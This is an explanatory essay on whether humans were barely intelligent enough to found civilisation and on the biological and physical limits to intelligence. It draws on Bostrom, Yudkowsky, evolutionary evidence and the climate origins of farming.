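# The Intelligence Needed to Start Civilisation and the Physical Limits on Intelligence

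## The question and the terms it needs

Humans are the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, a society that accumulates science and machinery from one generation to the next. Writers disagree about what this implies about human intelligence. Some place it near the minimum needed to build such a civilisation, and others near the maximum that nature or physics allows. The answer matters for estimating how far evolved minds and machines could exceed human intelligence.

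The best-known statement of the low view is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a book about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Bostrom wrote that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*). In his view, humans filled this niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it.

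James Miles, who writes on evolutionary theory, took the opposite view in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024). He holds that natural selection stops acting on intelligence once culture takes over, so no species anywhere will evolve beyond roughly the human level.

Bostrom and Miles disagree about less than it seems, because Bostrom's remark is about how much intelligence a species needs to start a civilisation, while Miles's essay is about the level at which evolution stops raising intelligence.

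### Three quantities on one line

The *selection threshold* is the lowest intelligence at which a species can start a technological civilisation. The *biological ceiling* is the highest intelligence that a brain made of neurons could reach in a body that evolution can produce. The *physical ceiling* is the highest intelligence that any arrangement of matter could reach under the laws of physics. *Overshoot* is how far a species' intelligence exceeds the selection threshold when its civilisation begins.

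The order of these levels follows from the definitions. Humans started a civilisation, so they are at or above the selection threshold. Evolution produced the human brain, so humans are at or below the biological ceiling. Brains are made of matter, so the biological ceiling cannot be above the physical one. The line below, which is not drawn to scale, shows this order and marks the part that each of three common claims is about.

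```
T-------H---------------B-------------------------P--->  more intelligence

|<----->|  humans barely made it
        |<------------->|  evolution can go no higher
        |<--------------------------------------->|  machines can go far higher

T  selection threshold
H  humans, when their civilisation began
B  biological ceiling
P  physical ceiling
```

Bostrom's remark amounts to the claim that human overshoot, the stretch from T to H, is small. Nothing follows from it about the rest of the line. In principle, a small overshoot could go together with a low biological ceiling. T, H and B would then be close together, and humans would be near both the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation and the maximum that can evolve. Bostrom also rejects the high view, but that claim needs separate support. organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, a collection of passages from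 the same book, includes the statement that there is no reason to think *Homo sapiens* has reached the "apex of cognitive effectiveness attainable in a biological system".

Titles are a poor guide to which ceiling an author means. Miles's title mentions the universe, but the conclusion covers only intelligence that arises naturally, which excludes machines. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* is about whether physics limits the evolution of neuron-based intelligence, which is also a question about the biological ceiling.

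Claims about the physical ceiling mostly come from people who write about artificial intelligence (AI). *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than human ones, even without any improvement in the quality of their thinking. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems working together are counted. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, sees no reason to suppose that humans are close to the limits of intelligence, or that those limits must lie far above us.

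An argument about the intelligence needed to start a civilisation can easily turn into one about the physical limits on intelligence. In *why do people think humans are stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that slightly less clever hominids lived for millions of years without starting a civilisation, so humans must be about as stupid as a founding species can be. The commenter also sees no reason to think that humans are near any limit. The hominid record is evidence only for the first claim, and for the second the commenter relies mainly on an analogy with the first air-breathing animals and the first winged dinosaurs, whose descendants did far better.

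The point H is also ambiguous. Walsh notes that human intelligence is a spread of values, so "the human level" could mean the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. A civilisation might depend on either. Bostrom regards the spread as narrow. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he writes that the gap between a dumb and a clever person looks large only from a human point of view, and that the two minds are nearly indistinguishable.

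### A definition that fits apes, people and machines

For comparisons this broad, intelligence can be taken as success at reaching goals and solving new problems across many environments. The idea comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter looked for what ten psychologists' definitions had in common. In all of them, an individual with some goal deals with surroundings it does not fully know and succeeds to a greater or lesser degree. Legg and Hutter summarised this as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still examines this as a candidate definition. Legg and Hutter also expressed it as a formula, though no computer can evaluate it exactly.

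The definition does not require any particular abilities. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, so a machine with capacities that humans lack can still count as highly intelligent. Breadth does matter, because a program that plays the board game Go better than any person but does nothing else succeeds in only one environment.

Success also has to mean achieving the agent's own goals, not merely surviving. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. This matters when the argument turns to evolution, because natural selection favours intelligence only where it helps to produce offspring.

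An agent with little intelligence may eventually solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of possible solutions, and an agent that solves it at once may only be relying on experience. Legg and Hutter therefore stress how quickly an agent learns, given the constraints of the problem.

Culture complicates comparisons between species. People with schools, textbooks and computers achieve goals that their ancestors could not. Genewein and colleagues observe that this makes human performance a changing standard. A fair comparison has to fix a date, which for overshoot is the start of civilisation, before most of those aids existed.

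### Why IQ cannot measure the distance to a ceiling

The intelligence quotient (IQ) seems the obvious unit for the line above, and Miles uses it that way, predicting that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of around 100.

IQ began as a ratio. The psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age. The result was multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Designers of modern tests instead fit the scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, commonly in the United States, a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. A score now shows how a person ranks against other people. If everyone on Earth became twice as capable overnight, the average would return to 100 as soon as the designers updated the curve. Even the top score depends on how many people are ranked. On this curve, the highest-ranked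 of eight billion people would score about 195, whatever that person could do.

In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the psychologist Richard Haier (2014) explains that IQ scores only show where people stand relative to others. A person with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2% of the population and a person with an IQ of 100 is in the middle, but the first is not 30% smarter than the second. A rise from 100 to 103 is also not equal to a rise from 133 to 136. Inches and litres have a true zero, so 100 inches is twice as long as 50 inches, but Haier writes that no such scale exists for intelligence. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* goes further and argues that IQ scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people but do not show how far apart they are.

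The problem is worse for machines. Legg and Hutter point out that some machines could outperform others by many factors of ten, and that the whole distribution would keep shifting as technology improved. They conclude that an absolute measure would be more useful than a ranking.

Even an absolute measure of intelligence would leave a choice of scale. Walsh notes that growth that looks exponential on one scale becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. So a claim that humans are "near" the threshold or "far" from a ceiling should state its units. In practice, writers borrow units from something measurable, such as brain size, speed or amount of computation.

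### Thinking faster, thinking better and thinking in larger groups

Ranking minds along a single line also hides the different ways they can improve. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of a baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

Speed is the simplest case. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition, which covers any system that has the abilities of an ordinary human mind but works at a far higher speed. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in a computer, that runs ten thousand times faster than the brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, five years of work on a thesis would take a little over four hours.

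Quality is harder to define. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe a system at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". The difference between humans and other animals gives some idea of what this means. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Walsh adapts the example, saying that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Vinge called the speeding up of a human-like mind "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for something more.

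Collective size is the number of minds working together, as in a company or a research field. A larger group helps most when people can split a task into parts and work on them at the same time. It helps little with looking up one fact on the internet. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. Groups also have to put effort into communicating, though they can bring a variety of knowledge that one mind may lack.

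Enough of one kind of intelligence can eventually produce the others, since a fast mind or a large group could work on designing a better mind, but their limits differ. The speed of signals limits how quickly a mind can think and how far apart its parts can usefully be, while the effort of communicating limits how large a group is worth having. The distinction also matters for the selection threshold, because a species might cross it by living in larger groups that pass on more of what they learn, with no improvement in any individual brain.

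### Why a limit on computation is not yet a limit on intelligence

Physics sets limits on computation that people can quantify. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step by a computer, such as one addition or multiplication. Because the totals are huge, people compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and three are a factor of a thousand. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

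Forethought, a research organisation, measures the distance to the physical ceiling in *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold, or by one order of magnitude. Forethought estimates, in what it labels a rough research note, that better software, better chips and more chips could together add about 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth.

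To turn such a figure into a limit on intelligence, we need to know how much each extra order of magnitude increases success at reaching goals. That varies greatly with the problem and the method. For example, a puzzle might have *n* yes-or-no choices and one correct combination. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, so each added choice doubles the work. Ten times the computing power can then handle only about three more choices, and a thousand times the power about ten more. A solver who finds a rule that settles the choices one at a time needs just *n* steps.

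Genewein and colleagues describe the same thing in real systems. Adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and the breakthroughs have come from more efficient search. They also report that the number of FLOPs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year, which compounds to nearly five orders of magnitude over ten years. The same number of FLOPs can therefore produce very different levels of performance.

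There are also limits that more computing power cannot remove. Walsh points out that this is true of undecidable problems, which no procedure can solve in every case. For other problems, the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that even exponential improvement in machines cannot keep up, although approximate answers are often good enough in practice. Genewein and colleagues list limits like these alongside physical ones such as the speed of light, but caution that it is hard to tell from the list whether an advanced AI could accomplish a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing.

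## Why the first species to build a civilisation would be near the minimum

The argument that humans are only slightly above the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation is mostly about timing. A child who tries a door handle every day will first open the door when barely tall enough to reach it, because children grow very little in a day. Hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, also became more intelligent slowly. If a species starts a civilisation soon after it becomes able to, the first species to do so should be barely intelligent enough.

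The argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence rose gradually in the human line, without large jumps.
2. A species starts a civilisation soon after it crosses the selection threshold, where "soon" means soon by the standards of evolution.
3. Once a civilisation exists, culture changes far faster than genes do.

If intelligence rose gradually and civilisation started quickly once it was possible, its founders were only slightly more intelligent than the minimum needed. The same would then be true of the inherited intelligence of people today, whatever schools and computers have added, because culture has developed so quickly that genes have had little time to change since civilisation began.

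All this assumes that there is a threshold to cross. *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends that assumption by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains are biologically similar to ours, but chimpanzees do not write or do science at all. If they differed from us only in degree, we might expect them to do mediocre science. The comparison is evidence that the human line crossed some threshold after it split from the chimpanzee line, but not that humans are still close to it.

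### How the argument developed

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave an early version of this argument. According to *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, Gwern suggested that if people with lower IQs could have developed civilisation, we would now face the same problems with less ability to solve them. So we should not be surprised that humans find some of civilisation's problems hard. A species that could solve them easily would probably have been able to start a civilisation earlier, when it was less intelligent. The post disputes that intelligence determined when civilisation began, and points to climate instead.

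In his remark about the "stupidest possible" founding species, Bostrom adds that humans got there first. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* why being first could matter. Humans have driven many species extinct, including all other hominids, and have taken the role of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, then a more intelligent species that develops more slowly will usually not get the chance to build a civilisation.

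Bostrom also gives a reason to expect a species to start building a civilisation soon after it becomes intelligent enough. In his essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its main title with his later book, he calls human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If something else had held civilisation back, a species could have crossed the intelligence threshold and gone on evolving for a long time before it built one.

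*How intelligent are we?*, a 2018 post on the blog Technically Exists, gives the fullest statement of this argument. It estimates that rat-like brains took about 50 million years to evolve into chimpanzee-like ones, with major changes in structure, while the step from there to human brains took only about five million years and needed minor changes. The post infers that this later process was gradual and was unlikely to end exactly when civilisation started. Agriculture began roughly 12,000 years ago, about a four-hundredth of the time that step took. On this view, evolution may not have finished raising human intelligence when civilisation began, and civilisation now changes the world too quickly for evolution to matter. If a less intelligent ancestor had been able to start a civilisation, its descendants would be the ones asking how intelligent they are.

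In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report on whether a mind that improves itself could keep doing so, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) accepts that hominids crossed important thresholds, such as the ability to accumulate knowledge. But he doubts that a species as young as ours is already 99% of the way over them, "rather than 10% or 0.03%".

### Estimating the overshoot

A simple formula captures the timing argument:

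overshoot = rate of biological increase × delay

The delay is the time between a species crossing the threshold and starting a civilisation. If either factor is small enough, the overshoot is small.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that hominid brain volume rose from 450 to 1,350 cm³ over three million years, an average of 0.0003 cm³ a year. At that rate, a delay of 10,000 years would add 3 cm³, and a delay of 300,000 years, about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, would add 90 cm³. Yudkowsky gives a fourfold increase over five million years, which lowers the average rate to about 2 cm³ per 10,000 years.

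The average may understate the recent rate, because Yudkowsky describes the graph of hominid brain size over time as either straight or curving moderately upwards. The table compares a steady yearly gain with growth by a steady percentage, which puts more of the increase near the end. Both start at 450 cm³ and reach 1,350 cm³ when civilisation begins. The percentages in the table show the overshoot relative to the volume at that threshold.

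| Delay | Same gain every year | Same percentage growth every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 3 cm³ (0.2%) | 5 cm³ (0.4%) |
| 300,000 years | 90 cm³ (7%) | 140 cm³ (12%) |
| 1 million years | 300 cm³ (29%) | 414 cm³ (44%) |

Yudkowsky notes that some living people have brains 25% larger than average. So in this example, even a species delayed by 300,000 years would be closer to the threshold than some people are to the average. The overshoot would exceed the range found among living people only after a delay of around a million years.

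The formula fails if intelligence rises in jumps. A species that crosses the threshold in one large step could overshoot it by as much as that step plus whatever evolution added during the delay. Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt that this happened. Human brains look much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and probably many small adjustments. Complex adaptations also have to evolve in sequence. If one gene is useful only alongside another, selection cannot favour it strongly until the other is common.

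The slow spread of beneficial mutations also supports the premise that culture changes faster than genes. By a standard approximation that Yudkowsky uses, a mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N* individuals. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, this is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Agriculture is a little over half that old. Most such mutations disappear by chance, since each has a probability of only about 2*s*, here 6%, of spreading to everyone.

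However, Yudkowsky mentions molecular evidence that human genetic change may have sped up a hundredfold since the start of agriculture. Much of this change may involve traits such as skin colour and the digestion of milk and wheat, but some could involve intelligence, which would weaken the claim that living people resemble the founders. It would not change the overshoot, which depends on what happened before civilisation began.

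### Why brain volume is a poor measure of intelligence

The example used brain volume because skulls preserve it, but the argument is about intelligence, and brain size is only a rough guide to that. According to Yudkowsky, the correlation between brain size and IQ among living people is around 0.3, which means that differences in brain size are associated with only about 9% of the variation in IQ. Even that may exaggerate the effect of size, because good nutrition and resistance to parasites in childhood could increase both brain size and IQ. The mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation one of the most intelligent people in history, apparently did not need a brain even twice the average size.

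Brain volume is no better for comparing intelligence between species. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, but they did not found a civilisation. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly under strong selection, so if size alone had been enough, humans would probably have evolved from early hominids much faster.

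An extra 90 cm³ could therefore come with a large gain in intelligence or almost none. The example's proportions of time still apply, however. If intelligence rose evenly over three million years, on whatever scale, a tenth of the rise came in the last 300,000 years and a three-hundredth in the last 10,000.

### What being near the minimum says about the maximum

Even if the timing argument is right and the founders were just above the threshold, the upper limit on intelligence could be far above their level or only slightly above it. We therefore can't conclude from the timing argument alone that much higher intelligence is possible.

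Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. To compare two hypotheses, we multiply the odds between them before the evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the odds stay the same.

There are four hypotheses about the ceiling on intelligence. It could be below the selection threshold, just above it, twice as high or a thousand times as high, on some suitable scale. The evidence is that a civilisation's members find that its founders were barely above the threshold. The starting probabilities in the table are invented.

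| Ceiling | Probability before | Probability of the evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Just above the threshold | 10% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Twice the threshold | 30% | 1 | 37.5% |
| A thousand times the threshold | 40% | 1 | 50% |

The physical limit on intelligence can't be below the threshold for starting a civilisation, because then no species could have started one. If intelligence rises gradually and civilisation starts soon after a species reaches the threshold, the other three hypotheses all predict that the first civilisation will start just above the threshold, however much higher the limit is. These hypotheses become more probable only because the 20% assigned to the impossible one is divided among them in proportion, so the odds among them remain 1 to 3 to 4.

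Several writers skip this step. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* quotes Bostrom's remark about the founding species directly after denying that Einstein's level is a fundamental limit, as if the remark supported the denial. Technically Exists is more careful and argues separately that the minimum intelligence needed for a civilisation is unlikely to also be the maximum that physics allows. That is a judgement about prior probabilities, and a reasonable one for the physical ceiling, since nothing obvious connects the demands of founding a civilisation with, say, the speed of light. But the timing argument gives someone who starts with a different view no reason to change it.

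The history before civilisation could be more informative. Suppose the fossil and archaeological record showed that hominid intelligence rose for millions of years and then stayed level for several hundred thousand years before civilisation began. We would expect such a plateau if evolution had reached a biological ceiling, but it could also have other causes, such as disadvantages of further intelligence that outweighed the benefits. If a plateau were four times as likely under a ceiling just above the human level as under the higher ones, the table's probability for the nearby ceiling would rise from 12.5% to about 36%. The physical ceiling could still be far away, because machines need not share the brain's constraints.

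A plateau would also undermine the timing argument. If intelligence did not increase biologically during the delay, the formula is no reason to think the overshoot was small. A species could have levelled off well above the threshold before it built a civilisation.

### The effect of there being someone to ask

The table is based on the assumption that a civilisation exists to look back on its own origins. This is an observation selection effect, and Shulman and Bostrom's paper is about how such effects change what we can learn from evolution.

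The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, have argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably produce it in machines too. Shulman and Bostrom object that evolution's success on Earth may have been extraordinary luck. They compare two scenarios. In one, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Every civilisation in either scenario will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so we seem unable to tell from that fact alone which scenario we are in.

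Whether that is true depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Before learning their room numbers, people who use only self-sampling consider heads and tails equally likely. Those who add self-indication consider tails a hundred times more likely, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Someone then learns that their room is among the first ten, which was certain under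 heads but had only a 1% chance under tails. With self-sampling alone, the probability of heads rises to 100/101. With self-indication, this evidence for heads cancels the earlier preference for tails, and the two are equally likely.

Self-indication, applied to evolution, strongly favours the scenario where intelligence evolves easily, because that scenario contains vastly more observers. It does so even despite very strong contrary evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this may seem objectionable.

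The same dispute affects the table of ceilings. The table holds under self-sampling alone, but under self-indication it holds only if all three possible ceilings would lead to equally many observers like us. Fewer species might cross the threshold if the ceiling were just above it, in which case self-indication would shift some probability towards the higher ceilings.

For those who reject self-indication, Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that observers were not bound to see. One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses independently evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved high intelligence on separate branches. Human civilisation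 could have existed even if none of these animals had become intelligent, so their intelligence suggests that evolving fairly complex brains from simple nervous systems does not take extreme luck.

The evidence has gaps. Octopus or crow brains may work in ways that could never scale up to human-level intelligence. All these animals also inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once and may have done so by luck. No other lineage has reached the human level, although we would expect this if the first species to reach it prevents others from doing so.

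The other source is timing. Shulman and Bostrom define a "hard step" as one that would, on average, take longer than the period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps in a time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>, so a planet that completes many of them will usually do so near the end of that period. Earth seems to have about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so humans appeared when 80% of the time had gone. With seven hard steps, only 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished that early, and with dozens of steps almost none would.

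On the lucky planets, hard steps also tend to be spread evenly through history, whatever their difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Among the people who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a hundred tend to take about the same time. Two hard steps are therefore unlikely to fall close together. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

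This gives some support to the premise that intelligence rose gradually, because it counts against the idea that a series of rare accidents separated apes from humans. But the paper is about how hard it was to reach human-level intelligence. Whether that was easy or took great luck doesn't determine how much higher intelligence could go.

### Did improvement slow near the human level?

Yudkowsky argues that the record of hominid evolution shows no sharply diminishing returns to natural selection for intelligence. If the biological ceiling were just above us, we might expect further improvements to have become harder and harder as hominids approached it.

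The simplest evidence is how long each stage of human evolution took. The early hominid *Australopithecus* evolved into *Homo erectus* over about 3.2 million years, and *Homo erectus* into *Homo sapiens* over about 1.8 million. If progress had become ten times harder, the later stage should have taken much longer or achieved much less. Yudkowsky admits that the species labels are somewhat arbitrary points on the fossil record and that nobody has a precise measure of how much intelligence rose between them. He relies on a general impression that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat shapes suited to speech show no slowdown.

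Yudkowsky argues that as hominid brains became more efficient, additional brain tissue became more worth having. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink, but hominid brains grew. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

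The lack of rivals to humans also suggests that each improvement in intelligence was not much harder than the last. If it were, species that started later should have nearly caught up, but humans are far ahead. By contrast, millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by having far better poison than the rest.

If Yudkowsky reads the hominid record correctly, it lowers the probability of a biological ceiling just above the human level. It gives little evidence about whether the ceiling is at twice the threshold for civilisation or a thousand times it, because neither would necessarily have slowed hominids down yet. For intelligence above the human level, Yudkowsky argues mainly that there is no known reason for further gains to become sharply harder at exactly that level, and that human minds show signs of being poorly designed for many tasks. For instance, most people cannot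 multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger. Competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does. If selection on hominid brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, the last 1.8 million years could have included an enormous amount of selection, and each unit of it could have produced a smaller gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably strengthened, but replies that the gain from each useful mutation cannot have become tiny, because mutations with tiny advantages rarely spread. This reply is weaker if sexual selection was important. If everyone prefers the most intelligent mate available, even a trivial improvement in thinking could bring many more offspring. Yudkowsky concedes that the estimate should be lower to the extent that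 this happened.

Another objection is that humans' advantage over chimpanzees came from gains that can happen only once. Language let people pool what they knew, and larger populations gave them more to pool. If that explains most of the difference, improving individual minds further may bring nothing comparable. Yudkowsky answers that the printing press seems to have brought greater gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if the main benefit came from crossing a threshold long before. Humans also still lack abilities that could bring further gains, such as expanding onto new hardware or carrying out long chains of reasoning without error. Yudkowsky grants, though, that a claim about one-time gains is hard to confirm or refute from growth records alone.

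Recent brain size is the hardest part of the record to fit with a steady rise in intelligence. Difficult births may limit the size of a baby's head, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Yudkowsky concludes from this, and from the large brains of Neanderthals, that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. The benefits of more thinking or more brain tissue may have levelled off. Intelligence could still have risen through better brain organisation while brains stayed the same size or even shrank, but skulls preserve little evidence of that. Brain size could also have levelled off because more intelligence, though still possible, no longer led to more children.

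## Whether intelligence was what delayed civilisation

The timing argument assumes that a species starts a civilisation soon after it becomes intelligent enough. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and farmed for less than 12,000, so people lived without farms for about 96% of the species' history. If something other than a lack of intelligence caused most of that delay, humans could be further above the selection threshold than Bostrom's remark suggests.

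### When farming and cities began

Most of the farming dates below come from Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger's 2001 paper on climate and the origins of agriculture, *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* The Pleistocene was the epoch of repeated ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm period since the last one. The dates for Ur, an early city in what is now southern Iraq, come from *How minimal is our intelligence?*, the 2012 post that disputes the timing argument.

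| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 300,000 | Oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco |
| 130,000–110,000 | Last warm period before the present one |
| 110,000–12,000 | Last glacial period |
| 14,500–12,900 | The Natufians of the Near East live in villages and gather wild wheat and barley |
| 12,900–11,600 | Glacial conditions return (the Younger Dryas), and the Natufians go back to a mobile life |
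| 11,600 | The Holocene begins, and people in the Near East start to domesticate plants |
| 8,500 | Advanced farming in northern China |
| 6,000 | Farming of local plants in eastern North America; Ur is a trading village |
| 5,000 | Ur is the centre of a city-state |

Cities followed farming within several thousand years, which is quick by the standards of evolution. The long wait came before farming.

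Richerson and colleagues list seven well-understood regions where people began farming independently, including northern China, central Mexico and the Andes, and two disputed ones. Each region started with its own plants. In eastern North America these included sunflowers and a local squash, and maize from Mexico arrived about 4,000 years later. None of the regions seems to have had farming neighbours when farming began there.

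If the seven regions had started independently, each equally likely to start at any time in the last 300,000 years, the probability that all seven would start within the last 12,000 years would be 0.04<sup>7</sup>, or about one in six billion. This exaggerates the coincidence, because people reached the Americas late and the earliest *Homo sapiens* may have been unable to farm at all. But even if the 300,000 years are shortened to 30,000, the probability is 0.4<sup>7</sup>, or about one in 600, so the regions probably shared a cause.

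A rise in intelligence is a poor explanation for why civilisation began when it did. It would require either that a set of mutations spread from the Near East to the Andes just as the sea was separating Asia from America, or that populations with little or no contact all reached the necessary intelligence within a few thousand years of each other. A change in the world's climate would have affected all of them at once.

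Shared ancestry could also explain why these populations began farming at similar times. They might all have inherited enough intelligence from common ancestors and then needed tens of thousands of years to learn about plants. Richerson and colleagues reply that people with modern abilities made no significant progress towards farming for about 30,000 years and then, in the Near East, went from simple gathering to farming villages in about 4,000 years, a pattern that slow, steady learning would not produce.

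### Grain, diet and a gene

In *How minimal is our intelligence?*, Reay argues that the main thing a village needs to become a city is food that keeps for several years, so that people can survive famines. Grain keeps much better than foods such as bananas. People in the Near East were storing it in stone pits by 9500 BCE, and by 6000 BCE they had buildings that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for at least four years. The region also had a long dry season that suited wild grains, and an unusual variety of them because three continents meet there. On this account, farming could not begin until the climate settled after the last glacial period.

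One of the post's figures is far too high. Reay says that hunting and gathering supported about one person per acre, or nearly 250 per square kilometre, but Richerson and colleagues call even one per square kilometre "very optimistic". Correcting the figure helps the argument, since it makes the difference between a foraging camp and a city even greater.

The climate was also warm 130,000 years ago, so Reay needs another reason why nobody built cities then. Reay proposes that early humans relied on fish from the lakes and rivers of central Africa for DHA, a fatty acid the brain needs to develop. On this account, they evolved a gene about 80,000 years ago that let them make DHA from other foods, so they could move away from the water and eventually reach the Near East. Reay considers this enough to explain why civilisation didn't start earlier, without any change in the brain.

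The claim resembles a finding in *Adaptive Evolution of the FADS Gene Cluster within Africa* (Mathias, Fu and colleagues, 2012), which compared the genomes of 1,092 people from 14 populations. Nearly everyone in the African populations carries variants of the FADS genes that convert plant fats into DHA more efficiently. The variants improved an existing ability. Mathias and colleagues estimated that selection for them occurred about 85,000 years ago, with an uncertainty of 84,000 years.

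Later work makes the gene an unlikely cause of the delay. *Evolution of Hominin Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Metabolism* (Harris, Ruczinski and colleagues, 2019) traced the efficient variants to a common ancestor about 688,000 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*. It also confirmed that almost all Native American ancestry carries the older, less efficient version, yet people in Mexico and the Andes developed farming on their own and later built cities. The efficient version was not necessary for leaving Africa either. *Limited Evidence for Selection at the FADS Locus in Native American Populations* (Mathieson, 2020) found from ancient DNA that a less efficient version was already common in northern Eurasia when the ancestors of Native Americans split off.

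In Europe, farming seems to have spread the gene, not the other way round. According to *The role of Beringia in human adaptation to Arctic conditions*, fewer than 10% of European copies of the gene were the efficient type 10,000 years ago, compared with 60–75% today. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (2026) describes the change as a probable adaptation to farmers' plant-heavy diet. Reay's points about grain and climate don't depend on the gene, but without the gene the post has no explanation for the previous warm period.

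### Farming in an unstable climate

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible during the last glacial period and, in the long run, unavoidable after it. Their evidence comes from layers of ice and sea-floor mud that preserve traces of past temperatures. In Greenland, the climate often changed sharply within decades during the glacial period, but has been far steadier in the Holocene, the period since. Similar swings occurred in places where people now farm. Off California, the water temperature varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, but by only about 2°C in the Holocene.

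Even now, bad weather destroys roughly 10% of a country's crops. The paper suggests that the kinds of droughts and floods we now see once a century might then have come once a decade, which would have ruined farmers in most years. Storage would not have helped much against several bad years in a row, which counts against Reay's emphasis on granaries. Gatherers could switch to whichever plants were doing well, but farmers depend on a few species and need generations to learn how to live on them. Plants also grew less well because the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene.

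This explanation requires farming to develop at a moderate speed. If people could invent it in a century or two, they would have done so in every calm spell of the glacial period. If they needed 50,000 years, they would not have managed it in the Holocene. The 4,000 years it took in the Near East, one of the fastest cases, falls between these limits.

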